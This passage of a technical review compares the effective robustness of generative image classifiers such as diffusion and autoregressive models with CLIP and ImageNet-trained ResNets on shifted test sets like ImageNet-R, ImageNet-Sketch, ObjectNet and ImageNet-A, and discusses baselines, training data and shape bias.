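| DiT-XL | +1.7 | +9.2 | +14.3 | +5.3 |
| SiT-XL | −7.2 | +1.5 | +11.3 | +4.1 |
| A-VARC+-XL | −8.5 | −8.2 | −18.6 | −17.4 |

The baseline has only five ResNets, and RandAR-XL and DINOv2-XL are both beyond its range. RandAR-L and DiT-XL are within it, so their effective robustness values don't depend on extrapolation. RandAR-L can also be compared directly with ResNet-152, because their ID accuracies are similar (78.0% and 78.3%). RandAR-L is 5.0 points more accurate than ResNet-152 on ImageNet-R and 9.8 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch.

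The values for Gaussian noise are the least informative. The paper also includes a discriminative ViT-L, which is 16.1 points above the same line on noise, about as much as RandAR-XL. The ResNets are bad at this corruption. The line is also steep, so an error of 1.7 points in RandAR-XL's ID accuracy would change the prediction by about 6 points. RandAR's training also added noise to the image encoder's output. This isn't the same as noise in the pixels, but it might make RandAR more robust to it, and Sudakov and colleagues do not report results on noisy images for a RandAR trained without the added noise.

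ViT-L has no such advantage on ImageNet-R, where its effective robustness is −0.4 points. RandAR's results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are therefore better evidence of a real gain. Noise in training doesn't explain these results either, because RandAR-L scored slightly higher when trained without it, with 46.9% instead of 46.3% on ImageNet-R and 40.9% instead of 40.6% on ImageNet-Sketch.

Smaller models give a similar result on sketches. RandAR-B and ResNet-18 have nearly the same ID accuracy (70.8% and 70.6%), but RandAR-B scores 30.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, while ResNet-18 scores 21.2%. On ImageNet-R, RandAR-B leads by only 2.3 points. RAR-B, the other random-order model, has 3.3 points more ID accuracy than RandAR-B but does no better on either dataset, so its effective robustness is lower.

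Only some generative models and ways of scoring images give this advantage. SiT and A-VARC+ are well below the ResNet line on ImageNet-R, and A-VARC+ is below it on all four tests.

Averaging over token orders is one such choice. Going from one random order to 20 raised the accuracy of RandAR-L (trained without the added noise) from 35.1% to 46.9% on ImageNet-R and from 28.9% to 40.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. Both gains are about 12 points, compared with 9.9 on ImageNet. On the ResNet line, a 9.9-point gain in ImageNet accuracy corresponds to gains of only about 7 points on ImageNet-R and 8 on ImageNet-Sketch, so averaging also raises effective robustness.

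On ObjectNet, RandAR-XL scored 39.7%, compared with 32.1% for DiT-XL and 45.5% for DINOv2-XL. The line through the seven discriminative models that Li and colleagues tested predicts 39.4% at RandAR-XL's in-distribution accuracy, so RandAR-XL seems to have no effective robustness on this set. This comparison is approximate because it combines results from two papers.

### ImageNet-A among generative classifiers

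LlamaGen-XL has the strangest result in the comparison. It misclassifies 44% of ordinary photographs but scores 21.0% on ImageNet-A, more than DiT-XL and nearly as much as RandAR-XL. ResNet-18 is far more accurate on ordinary photographs but scores 1.2% on ImageNet-A. Few people would call LlamaGen-XL a robust classifier, but its effective robustness relative to the kinked baseline line would be about 20 points.

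In other results from Sudakov and colleagues, models also rank differently on ImageNet-A than on the other datasets. The larger LlamaGen is worse than the smaller one on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but better on ImageNet-A. RandAR-L trained in raster order scored 17.4% on ImageNet-A, while the random-order version with 20 orders scored 14.6%, despite being much better on the other three datasets. These rankings make more sense if the ImageNet-A score depends heavily on whether a classifier shares ResNet-50's mistakes than if ImageNet-A measures the same kind of robustness as the other datasets.

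DINOv2-XL's 11.2-point lead over RandAR-XL on ImageNet-A shows that generative training isn't necessary for a high score there. How much of the lead is effective robustness depends on the baseline. The steep part of the line from Taori and colleagues has a slope of at least eight, so the models' 1.4-point difference in ID accuracy could account for the whole lead. The line through the three ViTs has a slope of about 2.5, so on that baseline the difference accounts for only 3.5 points.

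The smaller DINOv2-L is closer to RandAR-XL in ID accuracy. Its 81.9% is only 0.6 points higher, but it scores 36.3% on ImageNet-A, which is 13.0 points higher. Even if ImageNet-A accuracy rose eight points for each point of ID accuracy, the difference in ID accuracy would explain only about 5 of those 13 points. DINOv2 therefore probably has higher effective robustness on ImageNet-A, although sampling error in the ID accuracies leaves some doubt.

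### Why DiT has two different ImageNet-A scores

At 256 pixels, DiT-XL scored 20.0% on ImageNet-A in Li and colleagues' tests but 15.3% in Sudakov and colleagues' tests. This 4.7-point difference is about half the effective robustness that remains for the 256-pixel DiT when the ViTs are the baseline.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference is far larger than the sampling error on 7,500 images. The test images seem to be the same, since both papers include ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-L/16, and each model's two ImageNet-A scores differ by at most 0.1 points. Both papers also use 250 noise samples per label and the same uniform weighting.

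However, the networks were different. Li and colleagues used the released DiT, which was trained with horizontal flips only. Sudakov and colleagues trained their own for 400 epochs (passes through the training set) and added random crops, which they say noticeably improved classification. Their DiT was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the released one. The new training may also have made its mistakes more like those of ResNet-50, which is normally trained with random crops too, but this is a guess, because Sudakov and colleagues do not report an ImageNet-A score for the released DiT.

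Chen and colleagues complicate this explanation, because they got 16.2% with the released DiT. However, they tested only 1,000 images, so the margin of error is 2.3 points. They also cut the list of labels to five after 25 noise samples, which can remove the correct label. The images were probably not harder, since the three ViTs scored slightly higher on this subset than on the full set. Both training and scoring may have contributed to the differences between the papers. Until someone tests the old and new networks with the same procedure, 15% to 20% is a fairer summary of DiT's accuracy at this resolution than either number alone.

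### Generated snow and cartoons

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found in *CNS-Bench* that DiT is less robust than discriminative models. Their benchmark consists of images made with Stable Diffusion 2.0. For each class and type of shift, they trained a small set of extra weights that changes the picture gradually, such as from a clear scene to heavy snow, so that they could measure accuracy at several strengths of the same shift. They used CLIP and DINOv2 to filter out pictures that no longer showed the right object. In a user study, about 1% of the images that passed the filter still showed the wrong thing.

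The diffusion classifier, DiT, was too slow to run on the full benchmark of 14 shifts and more than 192,000 images, so Dünkel and colleagues tested it on about 12,000 images with snow and cartoon shifts. Its accuracy dropped by 10.6 points on average. On the same images, accuracy dropped by 7 points for a supervised ViT and 5 points for MAE, which first learns to fill in hidden parts of images and then trains on the labels. DiT's disadvantage grew as the shifts became stronger.

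These drops in accuracy don't measure effective robustness because they aren't adjusted for differences in ID accuracy. Among 16 supervised ImageNet models, Dünkel and colleagues found that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy varied with the type and strength of the shift. For graffiti, the fitted line was steeper under a strong shift than with no shift. To tell whether DiT does worse on snow and cartoons than its ID accuracy predicts, we would need fitted lines for those shifts.

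The scoring rule may also have put DiT at a disadvantage. Dünkel and colleagues say they used absolute error because it gave the best performance. But Li and colleagues found that absolute error lowered DiT's accuracy on every test set, including from 64.6% to 60.5% on ImageNetV2 at 256 pixels. The experiment by Dünkel and colleagues also covers only two shifts, and all of its images come from a diffusion model. It is still evidence against a general advantage for diffusion classifiers, and it is consistent with the results on ImageNet-R, where DiT-XL is less than 2 points above the ResNet line.

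## Why contrastive models such as CLIP score above the ImageNet line

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in its training method and its training data, so either could explain why it does well on shifted images. Experiments that change one and hold the other fixed mostly suggest that the data is the reason.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

Each training step uses a batch of N images with their captions. The image network turns image i into a vector u_i, and the text network turns caption j into a vector v_j, both scaled to length 1. The similarity of the two is

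s_ij = u_i · v_j / τ

where τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss for the batch is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ) + log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji) ) ]

The first term is the loss of an ordinary classifier that picks the caption of image i out of the N captions in the batch. The second term is the loss for the reverse task, picking the image that belongs to caption i. Both terms only require the model to capture what distinguishes the image from the others in the batch, so it doesn't have to account for the whole image.

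In zero-shot use, class descriptions replace the captions. Users often write several descriptions per class and average their vectors. The class vectors stay the same for every image, so classifying a new photograph takes one pass through the image network.

### The gap that OpenAI reported

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that announced the model in 2021, compares a large CLIP with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet:

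| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, ViT-L | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP and ResNet-101 have the same ID accuracy, so the baseline line predicts the same OOD accuracy for both. The gap between their actual OOD accuracies on each dataset is therefore the difference in their effective robustness, and it equals CLIP's own effective robustness if ResNet-101 lies exactly on the line. Ordinary networks fall up to a few points above or below the line, which matters for CLIP's 5.8-point lead on ImageNetV2 but hardly for its 51.2-point lead on ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-A gap is the hardest to interpret because that set consists of photographs that ResNets get wrong.

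### Five possible causes

OpenAI's researchers had already found that the architecture and size of the network made no difference to CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues considered five other explanations: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions, the prompts used at test time and the contrastive loss. For training-set size, they relied on the earlier finding that training on random parts of a dataset moves a model along the line. They tested the other four themselves.

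Testing the effect of captions without changing the images requires images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, and an old release of the dataset lists the web address of every image, so the original titles, descriptions and tags could be recovered. ImageNet-Captions pairs this text with 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. For 94% of these images, the text includes the name of the class.

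They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on the images and captions, and trained the same image network as an ordinary classifier on the images and labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line on the natural shifts, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's own text network, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, but found clear effective robustness in models trained on web data.

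This experiment is limited because the caption-trained models were poor classifiers. The best scored 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so a benefit on sketches would be hard to see. Accuracy rose to 50.5% when the only caption was a template such as "a photo of a goldfish", slightly above the ordinary classifier's 48.7%. With template captions, CLIP's loss is close to the ordinary classification loss. A CLIP model trained this way on all of ImageNet reached 76.6% and was no more robust than a classifier trained on labels.

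**Training images.** The next experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images with captions. CLIP models trained on it have effective robustness, so Fang and colleagues could test whether the robustness remained without training on the captions. They started from a network trained with SimCLR, which uses no text and learns to match two altered copies of the same image. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, using captions only to find these labels.

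| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model had similar effective robustness to CLIP, even though it had no text network and used labels for only 11% of the images. Models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet, with or without a text network.

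**Prompts.** In more than a hundred tests on a trained CLIP model, Fang and colleagues varied the class names, the number of templates and the words around the class name, including random words. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the classifier less accurate. The prompts changed effective robustness by about as much as mixing in random guesses would. For example, on the invented baseline used earlier, a classifier with 80% ID and 70% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 8.0 points. If it guesses at random among 1,000 classes on half of the images, its accuracies fall to about 40% and 35%, but its effective robustness rises to 10.7 points.

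**Contrastive loss.** SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV learn image representations without text, by comparing altered copies of images. When trained on ImageNet, all three had little or no effective robustness. A contrastive loss might still help when the images are more diverse. The YFCC experiment doesn't test this, because both of its models used contrastive training. Fang and colleagues also trained a plain classifier from scratch on the labelled part of YFCC, but it was too inaccurate for a useful comparison.

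*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trains CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same images with the same settings. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, learns from images alone and does not contrast different images with one another. The two models performed comparably on the robustness tests. Captions did help CLIP tell similar categories apart, and it led DINO by 9.3 points in one fine-grained comparison.

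Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions matter mainly because they make it easy to build a diverse training set without labelling it. The claim about the training distribution has held up better than the claim that captions themselves add little or nothing. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reopened the question of whether captions help, and *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) cites two 2024 studies in which richer captions made CLIP more robust.

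### Sketches in the training data

If the data explain CLIP's robustness, the simplest reason would be that web data contain images much like those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while the ImageNet training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. The pattern reversed for the ordinary validation images, at 0.14% for LAION and 2.67% for ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no similar image in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there.

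This correlation doesn't show how much of CLIP's accuracy depends on the similar images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them and trained CLIP again:

1. Start with LAION-200M, a version of LAION without duplicates, and add the ImageNet training images.
2. For each test image, find the most similar ImageNet training image. Similarity here means the cosine similarity of two images' vectors in an existing CLIP model.
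3. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
4. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

After this pruning, no LAION image is closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet image is. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained models.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
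| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned for six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a model trained on ImageNet with 68.3% in-distribution accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's effective robustness falls from about 36 points to 31 when the training images most similar to the test images are removed, so these near-copies explain only about 15% of the original 36 points.

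But the pruning removed only the images most like the test images. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, the pruning removed close matches to it but could leave sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether CLIP combines what it knows about sketches of cats with what it knows about photographs of dogs. They didn't try to remove all sketches, partly because it is unclear what counts as a sketch, since a photograph of a person with a tattoo, for example, is partly a drawing.

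*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on a subset of LAION containing only natural images, without renditions of any kind, to models trained on random subsets of LAION of the same size. The models trained only on natural images were much less accurate on renditions at every dataset size. Replacing 13 or 16 million natural images with renditions hardly affected accuracy on natural images.

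The two results are consistent. Renditions made up an estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample from LAION-200M, which would be at least 16 million images in the full set. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images, so more than 7 million renditions must have remained. CLIP apparently needs to have seen many sketches, paintings or cartoons in training, but not near-copies of the test sketches.

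Nguyen and colleagues, whose results Mayilvahanan and colleagues summarise, found that a model trained on data from two sources has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone.

### The choice of ID test set

Adding the ImageNet training images to LAION-200M, before any pruning, raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 68.7%. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by only 0.3 points, and its accuracy on ObjectNet fell by 0.8 points. The model recognised renditions and oddly placed objects about as well as before, but its effective robustness fell on both sets because its higher ImageNet accuracy raised the accuracy expected of it there.

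The same problem affects any comparison between ImageNet models and web-trained models. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of ID test set can reverse the result. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line when the ID test set was drawn from YFCC.

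Which model looks more robust can depend on the test set used to measure its accuracy without distribution shift. Suppose an ImageNet-trained model scores 75% on ImageNet and 50% on a web test set, a web-trained model scores 50% on ImageNet and 75% on the web test set, and both score 50% on shifted images. The web-trained model looks more robust when ImageNet is the baseline, because it does equally well on the shifted images despite scoring 25 points lower on ImageNet. For the same reason, the ImageNet-trained model looks more robust when the web test set is the baseline.

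Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once. If x is a model's accuracy on the first ID test set and y its accuracy on the second, the baseline is

β(x, y) = expit( w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b )

where expit is the inverse of the logit, and least squares gives the weights w_x and w_y and the constant b. On the logit scale, this is a plane instead of a line. The effective robustness of a model f is then

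ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_1(f), acc_2(f))

With k training datasets, the sum would have k weighted terms, but fitting it would require training many more models. In the invented example, equal weights would give both models the same predicted OOD accuracy, so neither would look more robust.

Web data have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues made test sets by searching captions or tags for ImageNet class names. They kept images that matched exactly one class and held out 50 for each class with at least 100 matches. This gave 22,550 test images from YFCC and 20,400 from LAION. To fit the plane, they trained models on each dataset alone, on random subsets of each dataset, and on mixtures of ImageNet and web data.

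### How far CLIP's advantage shrinks

For models trained on LAION, most of the advantage disappears when LAION is added as a second ID test set. The table gives average effective robustness in points, first with ImageNet alone and then with both test sets. The first group is 14 CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION images, which Shi and colleagues also used to fit the baseline. The second is larger models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, that were trained on LAION-400M and not used in the fit.

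| Shifted test set | LAION models, one ID set | LAION models, two ID sets | OpenCLIP, one ID set | OpenCLIP, two ID sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 | +38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 | +6.9 | −1.4 |
| Average | +6.0 | 0.0 | +22.6 | +1.3 |

The one-set figures understate the LAION models' lead over the ImageNet models, because the line was fitted to all the models together. The ImageNet models averaged 5 points below the line, so the gap between the two groups was 11 points, and this gap also shrank to zero. For CLIP models trained on YFCC, the average fell from 2.6 points to 0.8.

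The averages in the first group are near zero partly because least squares places the plane as close to those models as possible. The OpenCLIP models are a better test. Their average also falls nearly to zero, but a gap of 7.5 points remains on ImageNet-R.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. OpenCLIP can still be good at sketches, but its accuracy on them is about what one would expect from its accuracy on ImageNet and LAION combined. LAION contains renditions, so the LAION test set probably does too. If so, accuracy on that test set partly measures skill with renditions, and controlling for it also controls for some of the ability that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are supposed to test.

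The baseline's fit is consistent with this. Adding the LAION test set raised R² from 0.22 to 0.98 on ImageNet-R and from 0.28 to 0.94 on ImageNet-Sketch, but only from 0.85 to 0.91 on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the two in-distribution test sets are closer to each other than to the shifted sets, and that the shifted sets may be more familiar to web-trained models.

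The choice of ID test set also affects the effective robustness measured for ordinary classifiers trained without captions. Shi and colleagues compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with classifiers trained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the only ID test set, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2. With both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as ID test sets, the average was 0.6 points.

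### Comparing models with different training data

Suppose one model has training objective A and dataset D₁, and another has objective B and dataset D₂. The difference in their effective robustness has two parts:

ρ(A, D₁) − ρ(B, D₂) = [ρ(A, D₁) − ρ(B, D₁)] + [ρ(B, D₁) − ρ(B, D₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the objective on a fixed dataset, and the second is the effect of changing the dataset with a fixed objective. Measuring the two original models gives only the sum. Separating the two effects requires a third model trained with objective B on D₁, as Fang and colleagues did when they trained classifiers and CLIP models on the same images.

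The effect of training data can be large even between two web datasets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list scores for two CLIP models with the same architecture, one trained by OpenAI on its own data and the other trained on LAION-400M. The models have almost equal ImageNet accuracy (63.4% and 62.9%), but the LAION model leads by 7.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch and OpenAI's model leads by 9.8 points on ImageNet-A. Differences in training settings may explain some of these gaps, but the objective explains none of them because both models share it. A gap of 7 or 10 points between CLIP and a different kind of model trained on other data is therefore not evidence that either objective is more robust.

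Using several ID test sets reduces this problem only when the training data are known. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so outside researchers cannot draw a matching ID test set from them or train another kind of model on the same data.

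## Text-to-image generators compared with contrastive models

Like CLIP, text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Imagen learn from captioned web images and can classify images zero-shot. Comparing them with CLIP is therefore a fairer test of generative against contrastive training than comparing ImageNet models with CLIP, but the generators and CLIP still differ in their training images, architecture and size.

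### Stable Diffusion on ImageNet and ObjectNet

Li and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with two contrastive models: a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network, and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a much stronger transformer. They included the contrastive scores "for reference only" because the training data and architectures differ so much.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 58.2% | 40.0% |
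| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 61.4% | 43.4% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 76.8% | 69.2% |

A straight line through the two contrastive models has a slope of 29.2 / 18.6 = 1.57. At Stable Diffusion's ImageNet accuracy, the line predicts 40.0 + 1.57 × 3.2 = 45.0% on ObjectNet, and the same calculation on the logit scale gives 44.6%. The measured 43.4% is 1 to 2 points below these predictions, so Stable Diffusion shows no advantage over contrastive models.

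A line through two models is weak evidence, though, because it passes through both points exactly and so doesn't show how far an ordinary contrastive model might lie from it. If the ResNet-50 CLIP had scored 36% on ObjectNet instead of 40%, Stable Diffusion's effective robustness on the logit scale would be +2.4 points instead of −1.2. Deviations of almost 4 points are normal on this test set, even among discriminative models trained on the same photographs. Changing Stable Diffusion's ImageNet accuracy by its 2.1-point margin of error also moves the prediction by about 3 points.

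Effective robustness also depends on the choice of generator and scoring rule. Li and colleagues tested seven releases of Stable Diffusion, and the last column below gives the releases' effective robustness relative to the two-model line on the logit scale.

| Stable Diffusion version | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 51.7% | 38.1% | +6.5 |
| 1.2 | 57.3% | 39.4% | +0.6 |
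| 1.3 | 59.7% | 40.9% | −1.2 |
| 1.4 | 59.2% | 41.2% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 59.6% | 41.6% | −0.4 |
| 2.0 | 61.4% | 43.4% | −1.2 |
| 2.1 | 58.4% | 38.3% | −2.0 |

Version 1.1 is the only version well above the line, but its ImageNet accuracy is lower than that of either contrastive model, so its effective robustness depends on extrapolating the line. Scoring version 2.0 by absolute error instead of squared error lowers its ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points and its ObjectNet accuracy by 6.6, so its effective robustness falls from −1.2 to −5.2.

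Compared with models trained only on ImageNet, Stable Diffusion looks very robust. ResNet-18 scores 70.3% on ImageNet and 27.2% on ObjectNet. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is 8.9 points less accurate on ImageNet and 16.2 points more accurate on ObjectNet, so its effective robustness is at least 16 points higher than ResNet-18's if the baseline slopes upwards. The ResNet-50 CLIP has a similar advantage of at least 12.8 points. Since training data seems to explain most of CLIP's effective robustness, it may explain Stable Diffusion's too.

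Web training alone does not guarantee effective robustness, however. Li and colleagues also trained a discriminative classifier on features from Stable Diffusion, and it scored 56.6% on ImageNet but only 10.2% on ObjectNet. ObjectNet's licence forbids training on its images, so this classifier presumably learned from ImageNet labels. It used the same pretrained network as the zero-shot classifier but lost most of that classifier's accuracy on ObjectNet. Other pretrained models similarly lose effective robustness when they are fine-tuned. Li and colleagues used features from a single layer, and another layer might have transferred better.

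### Which test set is in-distribution?

Effective robustness uses ImageNet as the in-distribution test, which is an odd choice for Stable Diffusion. Its developers trained version 2.0 on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, a collection of web images. The filters kept images of at least 512 × 512 pixels with a high enough predicted aesthetic score and a low enough predicted chance of being unsafe for work. Li and colleagues applied the same filters to the test sets. The table gives the share of images that pass and the accuracy of two of the models.

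| Test set | Large enough | Aesthetic enough | Pass all filters | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | CLIP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.5% | 84.1% | 3.4% | 61.4% | 58.2% |
| ObjectNet | 98.8% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 43.4% | 40.0% |
| Aircraft | 98.6% | 95.7% | 94.4% | 26.4% | 19.3% |
| Food-101 | 61.5% | 90.5% | 56.3% | 77.7% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 88.5% | 75.6% |

By this measure, ObjectNet, the supposedly shifted test set, is closer to the training data than ImageNet is. Li and colleagues conclude that many of their test sets are completely out-of-distribution for Stable Diffusion, and they expect less strict filtering to improve its accuracy.

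The pass rates are a poor measure of image content, though. Most ImageNet photographs fail because they are too small, and a small photograph of a goldfish can look much like a large one. Stable Diffusion also does well on some datasets whose images fail the filters. It beats the ResNet-50 CLIP by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10, where no image passes, and trails it by 3.4 points on Food-101, where more than half pass.

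It may matter more that most ObjectNet images fail the aesthetic filter used on Stable Diffusion's training data. The filter probably removed many pictures with similarly odd angles and random backgrounds. If so, Stable Diffusion's ObjectNet score partly reflects its developers' preference for attractive images, and a generator trained on unfiltered data might do better.

One way to handle the uncertainty is to add a second ID test set drawn from LAION, as Shi and colleagues did for CLIP. Li and colleagues didn't have such a test set, so we can't tell from their results how much of Stable Diffusion's ObjectNet accuracy to expect from its accuracy on web images.

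### The generator's contrastive text encoder

Stable Diffusion gets its text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into vectors, from a contrastive model, so it isn't a purely generative alternative to CLIP. Version 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, and version 2.0 uses the one from OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, one of the two models compared with it above. The classifier's representation of the class names therefore comes from contrastive training, and only the image side is generative.

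Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 use the same text encoder, so the encoder can't explain the difference between them. But because that encoder was trained contrastively, Stable Diffusion's results don't show how well a generator would classify without any contrastive training.

Imagen's text encoder is T5, a language model trained on text alone. Li and colleagues predicted that Imagen would classify better than Stable Diffusion for this reason, but they couldn't test this because Google had not released the model. Clark and Jaini, who work at Google DeepMind, were able to test it. With one prompt per class and about 4,100 test images, Imagen scored 62.7% on ImageNet and Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 61.9%, a difference well within sampling error.

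Imagen was at a disadvantage because its classifier takes images at only 64 × 64 pixels. When Clark and Jaini shrank the ImageNet photographs to that size for the other models, the accuracy of the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, fell from 75.1% to 63.4%, and Stable Diffusion's fell to 34.6%. Imagen and CLIP are therefore about equally accurate on ImageNet at equal resolution. On other datasets, either model can be more accurate. Imagen scored 84.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with CLIP's 68.6%, but on Food-101 it scored 68.4%, while CLIP scored 83.9% even with shrunken images.

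### Seventeen shifted datasets

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) used 17 datasets originally designed to compare models with people. Five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs redone in the style of a painting, or objects with the texture of something else. The other 12 contain photographs with distortions such as blur, noise or rotation, most at several strengths. Ninety people had classified the same kinds of image in 85,120 laboratory trials. Clark and Jaini did not test the shifted ImageNet sets.

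The generators were Imagen, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Parti, an autoregressive text-to-image model from Google. All three used the prompt "A bad photo of a", followed by the class name. The table also includes two discriminative models: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and ViT-22B, a 22-billion-parameter transformer trained on 4 billion images.

| Model | Prompts per class | Average accuracy | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
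|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 1 | 71% | 99% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 1 | 69% | 93% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 1 | 58% | 92% | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 1 | 55% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 80 | 71% | 57% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | – | 80% | 87% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 56% | 21% | 0.21 |

Imagen leads CLIP by 16 points when each uses one prompt, but CLIP closes the gap with 80 prompts. The wording of the class descriptions therefore matters as much here as the choice between a diffusion model and a contrastive one.

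The generators might also gain from more prompts. A diffusion classifier could use a different prompt for each noise sample without extra computation, but Jaini and colleagues used one to keep the experiment simple. The gain may be small, since when Clark and Jaini tried four prompts on CIFAR-100, the diffusion models' accuracies were all within 1.5 points of one another. It is debatable whether the fair comparison is with one prompt per model or with each model at its best, but Imagen is clearly ahead only with one prompt per model.

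Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of distortion. All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects and had trouble generating them on request. Imagen did as well as people on blurred images but badly on high-pass filtered ones, which keep fine detail and remove the broad areas of light and dark. Jaini and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how their classifier weights the noise levels.

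### Why these accuracies are not effective robustness

The table gives raw OOD accuracies. Calculating effective robustness also requires each model's accuracy on undistorted images of the same classes and a baseline that predicts OOD accuracy on the 17 datasets from it. The paper's tables contain neither, so they don't show how much of CLIP's 16-point gain from extra prompts is effective robustness. All of it is, unless the prompts also made CLIP better at recognising ordinary photographs, in which case the baseline would predict part of the gain.

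Clark and Jaini used the same classification method, but their ImageNet accuracies could overstate Imagen's effective robustness. Imagen has 62.7% accuracy on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 about 76%, yet Imagen is 15 points ahead on the shifted sets, so its effective robustness would appear far higher than the ResNet-50's. However, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while the 17 datasets use only 16 broad categories such as "dog" and "car". Confusing two breeds of dog is an error on ImageNet but not on these datasets, so a model that is poor at fine distinctions would appear more robust than it is.

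Even with a proper baseline, any advantage over ImageNet models could come from the training data. Imagen's training set contained about 860 million captioned images, some of which may well have been sketches, silhouettes and paintings. ViT-22B, a discriminative model trained on even more images, has the highest accuracy in the table.

### Shape, texture and human errors

The clearest difference between the generators and CLIP is in how they handle images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias measures which of the two a model follows:

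shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People have an average shape bias of 96%. The generators have 92% to 99%, higher than any discriminative model in the comparison. Shape bias does not measure accuracy, because it excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. With 80 prompts instead of one, CLIP's average accuracy rose by 16 points while its shape bias fell from 80% to 57%.

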